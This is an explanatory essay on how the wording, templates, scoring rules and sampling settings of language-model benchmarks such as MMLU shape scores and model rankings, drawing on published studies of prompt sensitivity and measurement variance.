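# Why benchmark prompts are never neutral: testing language models for the context in which they are used

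## What goes into a benchmark prompt

A language model benchmark consists of a set of questions or tasks, a procedure for giving them to the model, and a rule for scoring the replies. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and companies consult those scores when they choose a model to build on. A score depends partly on the model and partly on how people wrote and ran the test: which questions they included, what text they put around each question, how they got an answer from the model, and what they counted as correct.

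A prompt is the text that a language model receives. The model processes this text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The computation uses the instructions, line breaks and answer labels as well as the question, so any of them can change the probabilities, but it takes testing to find out whether the change is large enough to matter.

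### Fixed public test sets

Many of the best-known benchmarks are fixed sets of test questions and answers that anyone can download and run. Hardt (2025) describes the method behind them in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Researchers split the data into a training part and a test part, allow anything on the training part, rank models on the test part and let the models' builders compete. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces many of the method's principles to Bill Highleyman's 1959 doctoral thesis on recognising handwritten characters. In the 1980s a state-led project, the Common Task Framework, made shared datasets an accepted measure of technical progress. Statisticians advised keeping test data locked away, but Hardt observes that machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet.

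A large part of the appeal of standardised prompts was that they made models easier to compare. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* recalls how staff at Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, tried to reproduce and compare the scores of several published models and found it nearly impossible. Developers had released scores without code, and in most cases had tuned the prompts or the set-up to give their models the best chance. Hugging Face responded with a public leaderboard that tested every model on the same questions in the same order. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models had a similar complaint about MMLU, a widely quoted test. For *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), it standardised the prompts and published all of them, along with the models' predictions, so that others could check and repeat the work.

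Benchmarks also use multiple-choice questions because they are cheaper to score, since a program can mark thousands of answers without a human grader. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says automated benchmarks are particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but cannot meet every evaluation objective.

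Tests can differ even when they use the same questions. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face identified three separate implementations of MMLU, all using the same dataset. Following one question from start to finish shows how this can happen.

### One question, from the file to the score

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing examination. The test's mix of subjects, skills, formats and languages therefore partly reflects which exam questions were free to collect. Hendrycks and colleagues considered testing open-ended writing but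 decided against it because written answers are hard to evaluate and had no standard metric.

One benchmark question is a sentence with a gap: "The constellation … is a bright W-shaped constellation in the northern sky." The options are Centaurus, Cygnus, Cassiopeia and Cepheus. A question like this, without any wording or formatting added around it, is called an item. A dataset file stores each item as a short record, typically containing the question, the choices, the correct letter and the subject. The record does not specify the exact text that the model will receive.

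The template settles it. A template is the fixed text and layout into which a program inserts each item. With the template that Hendrycks and colleagues used, the prompt looks like this:

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about astronomy.

(five solved astronomy questions, each ending with its correct letter)

The constellation … is a bright W-shaped constellation in the northern sky.
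(A) Centaurus
(B) Cygnus
(C) Cassiopeia
(D) Cepheus
Answer:
```

A prompt that includes solved questions as examples is "few-shot", and one without any is "zero-shot". Few-shot prompting dates from a time when language models could only continue a text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that testers placed several complete examples before an unfinished one so that the natural continuation would be an answer. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside five questions per subject for this purpose and used the same five every time. Other tests use three, eight, or more.

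The model need not write anything after "Answer:" because the program reads the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the most probable as the model's answer. If the model's answer is C, which is correct here, the item scores one point. Accuracy is the share of items that score a point, and a headline figure averages this over the whole test.

Most current models are trained for conversation, so the harness has to fit the item into a dialogue. The harness is the software that sends prompts to the model, supplies any tools, and collects and scores the answers. Inspect Evals' *MMLU*, an implementation in a library from the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, moves the line naming the subject into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. It also turns each worked example into a short exchange between user and assistant,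 repeating the instruction every time. Because token probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models, the harness reads the letter that the model writes. It marks a reply in the wrong form as incorrect, so a model that names Cassiopeia in a well-argued paragraph can lose the point.

System prompts vary too. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a library the company used to produce published scores for its models, lists the system prompt for each model in its results table. Several models received "You are a helpful assistant." The o-series reasoning models received none because they did not support system prompts.

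### The same question with a free answer

A test author could keep the sentence and drop the options:

```
Fill the gap in this sentence. You may explain your reasoning first.

The constellation … is a bright W-shaped constellation in the northern sky.
```

The item still concerns Cassiopeia, but a guess is no longer right one time in four. The test now needs decoding settings, which control how an answer is sampled from the model's probabilities. The best known is temperature. Raising it makes the model choose less probable tokens more often. A length limit also matters, since a model that reasons at length may reach the limit before it answers.

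The benchmark's author then needs a way to find the answer in the reply. A program can search for a fixed phrase. *Scoring and Metrics*, part of the manual for the widely used lm-evaluation-harness, gives the example of a pattern that extracts the word after "The answer is". That pattern would miss a reply that ends "so it must be Cassiopeia". The author can instead use an LLM judge, a second language model that marks the reply correct or incorrect. Either way, the author must decide how to score borderline replies, such as "Cassiopea", "the Queen", or one that names Cassiopeia but adds that it might be Cepheus.

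Many other versions fall between these two. EvalScope, another harness, keeps MMLU's four options but tells the model to think step by step and put the letter of its answer on the last line. The table compares the two extremes and lists the choices the author had to make.

| Group | Choice | Letter demanded | Free answer allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which items | Source | Free exam questions online | The same |
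| Which items | Selection | The whole test portion | Only items that make sense without options |
| How they are asked | Instruction | A line naming the subject | A request to fill the gap |
| How they are asked | Options | Four, in a set order, labelled A to D | None |
| How they are asked | Worked examples | Five, the same for every item in a subject | None |
| How they are asked | System prompt | None | None, or a general one |
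| Sampling and scoring | Decoding | No sampling; token probabilities only | Temperature, length limit |
| Sampling and scoring | Extraction | The most probable of four letters | A search pattern or an LLM judge |
| Sampling and scoring | Rule for a correct answer | The letter is C | The name matches, with a policy on near misses |
| Sampling and scoring | Attempts per item | One | One or several, with a rule for combining them |
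| Sampling and scoring | Averaging | Every item counts equally | The same, or every subject counts equally |

The groups in the first column match a definition used by government evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an evaluation protocol as all the procedures carried out in a test, including decisions about which items to use and how to format prompts, query the model and score its outputs. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union.

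The groups are not independent. Dropping the answer options changes how the author asks a question, and it also removes the questions that depend on those options. For example, another MMLU question asks which of "these branches" of a nerve contain a certain kind of fibre, with "None of the above" among the options, and it can't be answered without the list.

Each group in the table contains finer choices. The lm-evaluation-harness' *Task Configuration Reference* has separate fields for the string between question and answer (by default a space), the string between worked examples (by default a blank line), and whether to draw those examples at random or take the first few in the file. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) distinguish three ways of scoring by probability. Symbol scoring, the method described above, compares the probabilities of the letters.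 Hybrid scoring uses the same prompt but compares the probabilities of the options' full text, "Cassiopeia" against "Centaurus", with an adjustment for length. Cloze scoring attaches one option at a time to the question and compares the resulting probabilities, so the model never receives the four options together.

Developers handle these details differently. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the company Liquid AI, describes an in-house harness that takes the model's most probable token and strips away spaces and line breaks. If what remains is not a valid letter, the harness uses the most probable of A, B, C and D instead. The report says this is meant to avoid missing correct answers because of their formatting. A stricter tester could argue that following the requested format is part of the task. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language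 Models* (2024) points out that without the extraction code or the model's outputs, an outsider can hardly tell whether a model failed to follow the format or didn't know the answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore treats answer extraction as part of the benchmark's definition.

Published scores often leave these details out. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) note in *Every Eval Ever* that leaderboards frequently omit settings such as temperature. They propose a standard record for every result, covering who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the generation settings, what the metric means and, where possible, the individual replies.

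Current benchmarks have largely moved beyond four-option questions, and their designers have more choices to make. *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes how the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an index of model ability. One test uses a hard subset of 40 problems out of 70, with five attempts at each. In another, on automating office software, a model scores zero on a task if it breaks a guardrail. A coding test combines automatic checks with an LLM judge. The firm also chose to weight knowledge work, coding, science and a general category at 25% each.

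### What "neutral" means

A choice is neutral for a conclusion if every reasonable alternative would lead to the same conclusion. In symbols, if *K*(*c*) is the conclusion a tester reaches after making choice *c*, and *A* is the set of reasonable alternatives to *c*, then *c* is neutral for *K*(*c*) when *K*(*a*) = *K*(*c*) for every *a* in *A*.

The definition ties neutrality to a conclusion because the same choice can change one conclusion without affecting another. Suppose that model X scores 84% and model Y 76% when the template requires a letter, and that they score 79% and 71% when they can answer freely. X is better in both versions, but a company that requires 80% accuracy would accept X on the first and reject it on the second. If the models instead score 84.2% and 83.9%, and a different template raises only Y's score by half a point, Y overtakes X, but both models meet the company's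 requirement with either template. The size of a change in score therefore does not by itself show whether the change matters.

Whether a choice counts as neutral depends on which alternatives are considered reasonable, because no choice is neutral if absurd alternatives are allowed and every choice is if only near-copies are. Statisticians face the same problem in multiverse analysis, which *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) describes as testing a set of defensible combinations of analytic choices to see whether an effect survives. There is no single correct set, and including many poorly justified alternatives can hide a real effect. A workable standard is to count an alternative as reasonable if a competent tester with the same purpose could have defended it before seeing any results. Labelling the options 1 to 4 easily meets this standard. Removing the options meets it if the purpose is to measure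 knowledge of astronomy, but not if it is to predict marks in a multiple-choice exam.

Using the same template for every model isn't neutral either, because the template may suit one model better than another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to hold the scoring criteria constant across models, but it is more flexible about prompts. Evaluators who want to find out what a model is capable of will learn little from a prompt that works badly for that model, and may need to adapt it.

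Taken literally, the claim that benchmark prompts are never neutral is false if even one conclusion holds under every reasonable choice of prompt and scoring rule. If model X scores above 80% with every reasonable template and scoring rule, and model Y scores below 40% with all of them, those choices are neutral for the conclusion that X does better on the test. A wide gap in ability does not guarantee such a result. A harness that accepts only a bare letter can put a strong model below random guessing because the model writes out its reasoning, as happened to one Google model that Inspect Evals tested. The claim is worth testing for the conclusions people actually draw: that one model is better than another, that a model is good enough for a job, or that it has improved by a certain amount.

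### A model and an application built on it

A company usually needs to know how a deployed application will perform, meaning the model together with its system prompt, retrieved documents, tools, settings and users. For example, a planetarium might offer an assistant to visiting schoolchildren. A child types "whats the zigzag one by the north star". The system prompt tells the model to answer in two sentences that a ten-year-old can follow, the software adds a star chart for that evening, and the child's earlier messages are still in the conversation. The prompt has no answer options or worked examples. A correct answer of C on MMLU is some evidence that the model can recognise Cassiopeia, but no evidence that it will understand the child's spelling, use the chart or keep to two sentences.

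NIST tests applications as well as models. In the glossary to its report on the ARIA programme, NIST (2025) defines an application as a system based on generative AI that it can reach and test through a software interface. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) points out that requirements and methods vary greatly between uses, and that evaluators have to tailor many parts of a test to one application. This makes tests of applications harder to share.

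Test developers sometimes choose a template with real use in mind. OpenAI dropped worked examples and role-play openings from its library in favour of simple instructions that let the model reason before answering, saying that this better reflects performance in realistic usage. But the planetarium's users are a particular group with their own habits. An application's target distribution is the range of inputs it receives and how often it receives each one. MMLU's distribution depends a good deal on which exam questions students could find free online in 2020, and the planetarium would have to check how closely its visitors' questions resemble them.

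## Measurement theory: a score as an average over chosen prompts

The planetarium has to compare its visitors' questions with MMLU's because a benchmark score is an average, and the result depends on how much each kind of question contributes. Take a test with several items, several templates and *R* sampled answers for each combination of item and template. Its score is:

```
S = Σᵢ wᵢ · Σₜ vₜ · (1/R) · Σᵣ yᵢₜᵣ
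```

The symbol Σ means "add up". The mark yᵢₜᵣ is the score for answer r on item i with template t, usually 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Adding up the marks for the *R* answers and dividing by *R* gives the average mark for that item and template. The weight vₜ is the share of the overall score that comes from template t, and wᵢ is the share from item i. Each set of weights adds up to 1. Decoding settings and the scoring rule have no symbols, but they affect every y.

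Benchmarks generally give every item the same weight and use a single template, which reduces the formula to the share of correct answers.

### The mix of items

Weighting every item equally is itself a decision. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that it assumes the items are a representative sample of the target distribution. If a benchmark contains seven extraction questions for every two reasoning questions, extraction counts three and a half times as much, whether or not users ask for it that much more often. They add that no distribution is correct for everyone, because the right one depends on the application.

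Suppose a company is choosing a model for an application that extracts facts from documents, reasons about them and drafts replies. It has accuracy figures for two models on each task:

| | Extraction | Reasoning | Drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Model B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Share of the public test | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Share of the application's requests | 20% | 50% | 30% |

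On the public test, A scores 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.820, and B scores 0.757. With the application's shares, A scores 0.690 and B scores 0.766. Both calculations use the same accuracy figures, so this change in which model scores higher, called a rank reversal, comes from the test and not from the models.

A's lead is 0.15 times the share of extraction, minus 0.20 times the share of reasoning, minus 0.02 times the share of drafting. A therefore leads only if the application receives at least a third more extraction than reasoning. If A had been better at all three tasks, it would have led under any mix, and the mix would not have affected the company's choice. Real models are often uneven enough for the mix to matter, and Ailem and colleagues found that reweighting items changed the rankings on major benchmarks.

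*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions that could have been in it. Generalized accuracy needs a wider margin of error because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Neither figure is the accuracy an application will achieve, because both cover only exam-style questions.

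### Why more items do not make up for a single template

The weights determine what a score is an average of. A separate problem is how far the score would move if the tester had drawn other items or templates of the same kind. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and other psychologists developed from the 1960s, deals with this problem. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, describes its aim as finding out how far a score carries over to other conditions that the researcher considers equally acceptable. The method divides the variance of a score, a measure of how much it would fluctuate, into parts. With *N* items, *T* templates, *R* answers to each combination and equal weights:

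```
Variance of S = item/N + template/T + (item × template)/(N·T) + run/(N·T·R)
```

The item part exists because some questions are harder than others, and the template part exists because a wording can make every question easier or harder. The item-by-template part covers wordings that help with some questions and hurt with others, and the run part covers different answers to an identical prompt. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, shows why separating these parts is useful. A set of models averaged about 83% on two tasks, one using small tables of data and the other testing whether arguments are logically valid. Results on the table task varied more from question to question than results on the logic task, but they varied less when a model answered the same question again.

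The template part of the variance is the only one not divided by *N*. Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.8 on 1,000 items, and its scores across templates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The item and run parts together have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000, which gives a standard error of about 1.3 points. The squares of the errors add, so the total error is √(1.3² + 3²), or about 3.3 points. The table leaves out the item-by-template part.

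| Items | Templates | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 3.3 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 3.1 points |
| Unlimited | 1 | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.6 points |

The last row need not take any more computation, because the tester can use each template on a different 100 items. With one template, a tester who accounts only for variation among items would report 80% plus or minus 2.5 points, but the full margin is 6.4 points.

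Adding items makes that mistake worse, because the reported margin of error shrinks while the score still depends on one template. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) demonstrates this with comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies. Messing had LLM judges choose the better reply, then calculated intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time. The true value was the average over three judges and five prompts. Intervals based on one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the true value only 78% of the time.

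Psychologists face the same problem with the pictures and words they show to participants. Most researchers would doubt a brain-imaging study that compared five people with five others, but *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that many routinely draw conclusions from equally small sets of stimuli.

Repeating the test doesn't help either, because a template's effect is the same in every run. Repetition reduces only the variation between runs, which may be small. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) ran models repeatedly on a coding benchmark and estimated that lasting differences between items accounted for 59% to 95% of the variance, depending on the model. Even endless repetition would therefore reduce the standard error by only 3% to 23%. Some benchmarks nevertheless base their margins of error on reruns alone. Messing reanalysed one of these, Terminal-Bench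 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks. The published margins separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but once he allowed for variation between tasks and harnesses, the margins overlapped for all 16.

The template sometimes contributes little to the error, however. In Messing's test on 200 MMLU items, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four templates, and all effects involving the template accounted for 2.7% of the variance. That range suggests a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, which would make the error in the example above 1.4 points for 1,000 items and one template. Doubling the items would reduce it to 1.1 points, and using ten templates only to 1.3. On a safety benchmark, prompt wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of LLM judge accounted for 43.8%. Messing therefore recommends a small pilot to find the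 largest source of variance before adding more of anything.

### Average, best and worst

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) argue in *State of What Art?* that the way a tester combines results from several templates should depend on the purpose of the test. They reworded the instructions for 39 tasks in many ways, checked the rewordings by hand and tested 20 models. For developers presenting a new model, they recommend the mean over all the templates, which shows how well the model performs across varied wording. For someone building a particular application, they recommend the score with the best template, since the builder can find that template and use it every time.

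A model's best score across prompts can be far higher than its mean score. On a task about rhyming words, two models tied for first place with a best score of 0.74, but their means were 0.17 and 0.15. Either would be a reasonable choice for a builder who controls the whole prompt, but a poor one for a chatbot whose users phrase their own requests. For products in between, Mizrahi and colleagues propose a combined score, which multiplies the best score by one minus the gap between best and mean. The model with a mean of 0.17 would get 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or about 0.32.

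Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) argue for a worst-case score in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*. They produced ten rewordings of each user query and recorded the lowest score among the eleven versions. A safety assessor has good reason to want this score, because one harmful reply can matter even if the model handles the other ten versions well.

| Score | Question it answers | Who is likely to need it |
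|---|---|---|
| Mean | How well does the model do when the wording varies? | A model developer |
| Best case | How well can it do with a wording chosen for it? | An application builder who controls the prompt |
| Worst case | Can an ordinary rewording make it fail? | A safety assessor |

Best-case and worst-case scores become more extreme as the tester tries more variants, but the mean does not. Suppose a model normally answers an item correctly, but each rewording has an independent 3% chance of making it fail. With 20 rewordings, the chance that it answers every one correctly is 0.97²⁰, or 0.54, so it will fail at least once on 46% of such items. That figure is 14% with five rewordings and 95% with 100, while average accuracy is 97% in each case.

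Cao and colleagues' results for Llama-2-70B-chat follow this pattern. Its average score against a reference model was 29.18. The worst-case score was 21.01 with two versions of each query, 13.95 with five and 9.38 with eleven, while the best-case score rose to 54.86. The worst-case score falls more slowly as versions are added because failures are not independent in practice and some queries are much more sensitive to rewording than others. Cao and colleagues considered ten rewordings sufficient because of this slowing, though the tenth still lowered the worst-case score by half a point.

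Part of the decline can also come from chance, because a model that samples its answers may fail once in 20 attempts at an identical prompt. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) ran each prompt only once, so it treats its estimate of prompt effects as an upper bound.

"Worst case" also has two meanings: the template with the lowest overall score, or the worst variant of each item separately. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) reports both for 12 models, tested on 3,679 multiple-choice items under 26 combinations of option order, prompt format and scoring method. One model, gemma4-31b, scored 31% under its worst combination but answered only 4% of the items correctly under all 26. It scored 89% under its best combination and answered 98% of the items correctly under at least one.

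A worst-case figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number and kind of variants tested. Two models' worst-case scores are comparable only if both were tested on the same number of variants. The growth may be what matters to a safety assessor, since an attacker can also keep trying. An assessor more concerned with ordinary users could report a percentile, such as the score that 95% of templates exceed, which stabilizes as the number of templates increases.

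Best-case scores need similar care because they rise with the number of templates tried. If template scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten averages 4.6 points above the mean, and the best of 20 averages 5.6 points above it. An application builder can keep that gain if the template is better, but some of it may be luck with the particular test items. Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking the chosen template on new items.

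### The same prompt for every model

Even if all this is true, one could argue that standard benchmark prompts still allow a fair comparison because every model gets the same prompt. This is correct for any effect that the models share. A template that lowers every model's score by three points doesn't change their ranking. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* gives separate measures of reliability for absolute scores and rankings.

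But models also respond to templates individually, and those effects remain after subtraction:

```
A's lead with one template = A's average lead + (A's own response − B's own response)
```

The defence works if the term in brackets is small compared with the average lead. For the Terminal-Bench harnesses, Messing estimated that these individual responses had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If they are independent and normally distributed, a true lead of 3 points would reverse under about 27% of harnesses, and a lead of 15 points under about one in 800. A shared prompt can therefore separate a strong model from a weak one, but it can't reliably rank close competitors.

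There is direct evidence that models respond differently to the same change in prompt. In Parupudi's tests, gemma4-31b came first under all six option orders when the answer options were labelled with letters, and qwen3-14b did when the same template used digits. Cao and colleagues ranked the eleven versions of each query separately for seven models. Agreement between the rankings was 0.238 on a scale from 0 to 1, where seven random rankings would average about 0.14. The average correlation between two models' rankings is therefore only about 0.11, although random variation in the answers may account for some of the disagreement. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), the best prompting method raised average accuracy by 6%, but some models gained much more than others, and the ranking of models changed on five of seven benchmarks.

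An alternative is to give each model its own best prompt. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) recommends this for choosing a model for an application, after finding that optimised prompts changed which model ranked first. But this is unfair in a different way, because the result depends on how much work went into each prompt. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. Developers can supply their own prompts, and a simulation showed that a model could change rank if its developer chose the best prompt while the others kept their defaults. Spending the same effort on every model's prompt would reduce the problem. If the company can't change an application's prompt, though, the right test is to use that prompt for every model.

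### Prompts drawn at random

The other defence is to assemble a pool of reasonable templates, draw from it at random and report the average score. This prevents the tester from picking a template that favours one model, and it lets the tester use the variance formula, which assumes that templates are drawn at random. But the result describes the average over that pool, so it still depends on which templates the tester included.

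Parupudi's results show how much the pool can matter. The model wrote out its answer in 24 of his 26 combinations, of which 18 labelled the options with letters and six with digits. Gemma4-31b won 16 of the 24 and qwen3-14b won eight, so a tester who drew one at random would have a 67% chance of naming gemma4-31b the best model. A tester who wanted to weight letters and digits equally could draw from each group half the time. That would lower the chance to 44% and make qwen3-14b the more likely winner. Neither pool is unreasonable, and Parupudi acknowledges that "the grid is a judgment".

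A single template can also change what a study finds. Messing's fifth MMLU template omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before the model gave an answer. He excluded the template because it did not ask for the same form of answer as the others. If he had kept it and marked those replies wrong, the share of variance involving the template would have been 70% instead of 2.7%. The exclusion is easy to defend, but the difference shows that a reported level of prompt sensitivity depends heavily on the rule for choosing templates.

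Li and Ni (2026) offer such a rule in *Measured or Real?* A tester should average over a feature if the reported result does not mention it and its settings are interchangeable, as with the wording of an instruction. If the result names the setting, as in "two-shot accuracy", each setting needs its own score. On the science test ARC-Easy, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points without worked examples but trailed by 16.6 points with two. Averaging the two settings gives Qwen2-1.5B a lead of 6.4 points and hides the reversal. Such cases were uncommon, occurring in 16 of 270 model pairs on four benchmarks, and most involved Llama-3.2-3B. Li and Ni decide what to average before looking at the data, and their statistical guarantee covers only the prompts they tested.

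A pool of prompts can include some flawed rewordings without much effect on the rankings. Mizrahi and colleagues had a language model write their rewordings, then checked them and rejected 10% on one benchmark and about 16% on another. Putting the rejected ones back barely changed the rankings by mean, best-case or combined score, except on one task where the scoring script seemed to be at fault.

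## Experiments that reword the same question

The most direct way to find out how much wording matters is to reword or reformat a question without changing its correct answer, then test the model again. These versions are meaning-preserving variants, and prompt sensitivity is how much a model's results change across them. Published estimates range from a fraction of a percentage point to 76 points, but researchers have changed very different parts of the prompt, and some of the largest effects shrink under a different scoring method.

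### From page layout to a single character

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of the prompt, for example by putting a field name such as "Passage" in capitals, changing the punctuation after it, or numbering the answer options with Roman numerals instead of letters. The worked examples and their order stayed the same. For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten layouts at random and recorded the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst. The gap reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, but the median was 7.5 points.

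The gap between the best and worst layouts overstates how much an ordinary choice of layout matters. If layout scores follow a normal distribution, a 7.5-point gap among ten layouts implies that two layouts picked at random differ by just under 3 points on average. That is still enough to reverse close comparisons between models. Sclar and colleagues found that when one layout put either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B ahead by at least 2 points, another layout put the other model ahead by at least 2 points about 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

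Mizrahi and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions rather than the layout. Across 6.5 million instances, paraphrasing changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, narrowed the change to the one character that separates worked examples. They tried 30 characters, including the line break, the comma, # and &, and got these results on MMLU:

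| Model | Highest accuracy | Lowest accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (&) | 18.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% (!) | 41.5% (#) | 23.5 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 29.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 16.1 points |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (@) | 33.0% (?) | 45.6 points |

Choosing the right character could put any of the ranked models in first place. But most characters lowered scores much less than the worst one did. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over all 30, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark accounts for more than half of the variance. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the gaps for the four open models were only 1.8 to 10.5 points.

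Llama-3.1-8B did worst with & and Qwen2.5-7B with #, both of which people use to separate or mark items in ordinary text. The results for question marks and closing brackets are weak evidence about reasonable alternatives, because few competent testers would separate examples with them. Su and colleagues also found that adding a line naming the separator raised average accuracy for all three models they tried it on, by as much as 27.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B on a test of common sense. The models had probably been losing track of where one example ended and the next began.

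### Typos, padding and paraphrases

For Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues tested a wider range of changes on six open models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used eight public tests, six of them multiple-choice, and sorted the changes into four groups:

- Word-level changes introduce typos, split or merge words, insert stray spaces, or delete common words such as "the".
- Padding puts spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the beginning and end of the prompt.
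- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanation.
- Paraphrasing uses GPT-4o to reword the question.

The next table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful change in each group. The figures are averages over the six multiple-choice tests, with no worked examples in the prompts.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
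| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Ordinary paraphrases hardly affected any model except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because a language model wrote the paraphrases, which could have standardised the wording and made the questions easier. Word-level changes hurt every model's performance, but the default setting for typos is severe, giving each word a 50% chance of being altered. In tests of two of the open models with different numbers of typos, accuracy fell fairly steadily as typos increased. A user who mistypes a word or two would probably lose much less accuracy than the table suggests.

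An LLM judge checked whether 2,400 altered questions had kept their meaning and found five that had lost information needed for the answer. Three experts who labelled a smaller sample largely agreed with the judge. This supports the assumption that the correct answers stayed the same, but a badly garbled question can pass the check if someone can still work out what it means.

Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variance in correctness came from changes to the prompt and how much from differences in item difficulty. The prompt's share was about half for most of the open models and over a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Because these are shares of the variance and not of the score, a strong model can have a sizeable prompt share and few unstable items. For a model with 90% accuracy, the prompt's share would be a quarter if the model answered 9% of items correctly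 on half of the prompt variants and its results on the rest never changed. For a model with 50% accuracy, a share of half would correspond to 50% of items behaving that way.

The share of variance due to prompts also depends on which changes the tester includes. On MMLU, Brittlebench attributes more than half of the variance to prompts, while Messing estimated 2.7%. Messing compared four tidy templates, whereas Brittlebench's variants included heavy typos and padding. The figures also come from different models, so both can be right.

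A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, counting any difference in order, however small. Rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, shows how much the rankings differed. Swapping two neighbours among six models lowers it to 0.94. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave average correlations of 0.87 to 0.91, which corresponds to one or two such swaps. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks changed the order much more, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.67. Even swapping first with second, third with fourth and fifth with sixth would only lower the correlation to 0.83.

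Several features of the experiment limit how far these results apply to current use. On the multiple-choice tests, the models had to reply with only a letter. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and Romanou and colleagues describe its results as a lower bound on how well it can do with altered prompts. Each prompt ran only once, so the prompt's share of the variance is an upper bound.

The test of whether reasoning helps covered only Claude Opus 4.5 and three of the word-level changes. Writing out its reasoning made the model more accurate overall, but the average loss from altered prompts fell only slightly, from 2.79 points to 2.38. An LLM judge also rated the reasoning lower when the prompts were altered. Claude lost little accuracy on these changes even without reasoning, so the result doesn't show how much reasoning would help a more sensitive model.

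### Twenty rewordings of each problem

An average score can hide many changes to individual answers. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) counted these changes in *The Wording Effect*. Their tool, BenchDrift, creates variants of a problem by changing its style, names, framing or organisation. One language model writes the variants, a second discards any whose correct answer has changed, and a third marks the replies. They tested eight open models on 500 problems each from MMLU, the school mathematics test GSM8K and the more difficult MATH-Hard. Each problem had about 20 variants on average, and the models wrote out their reasoning at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from the answers.

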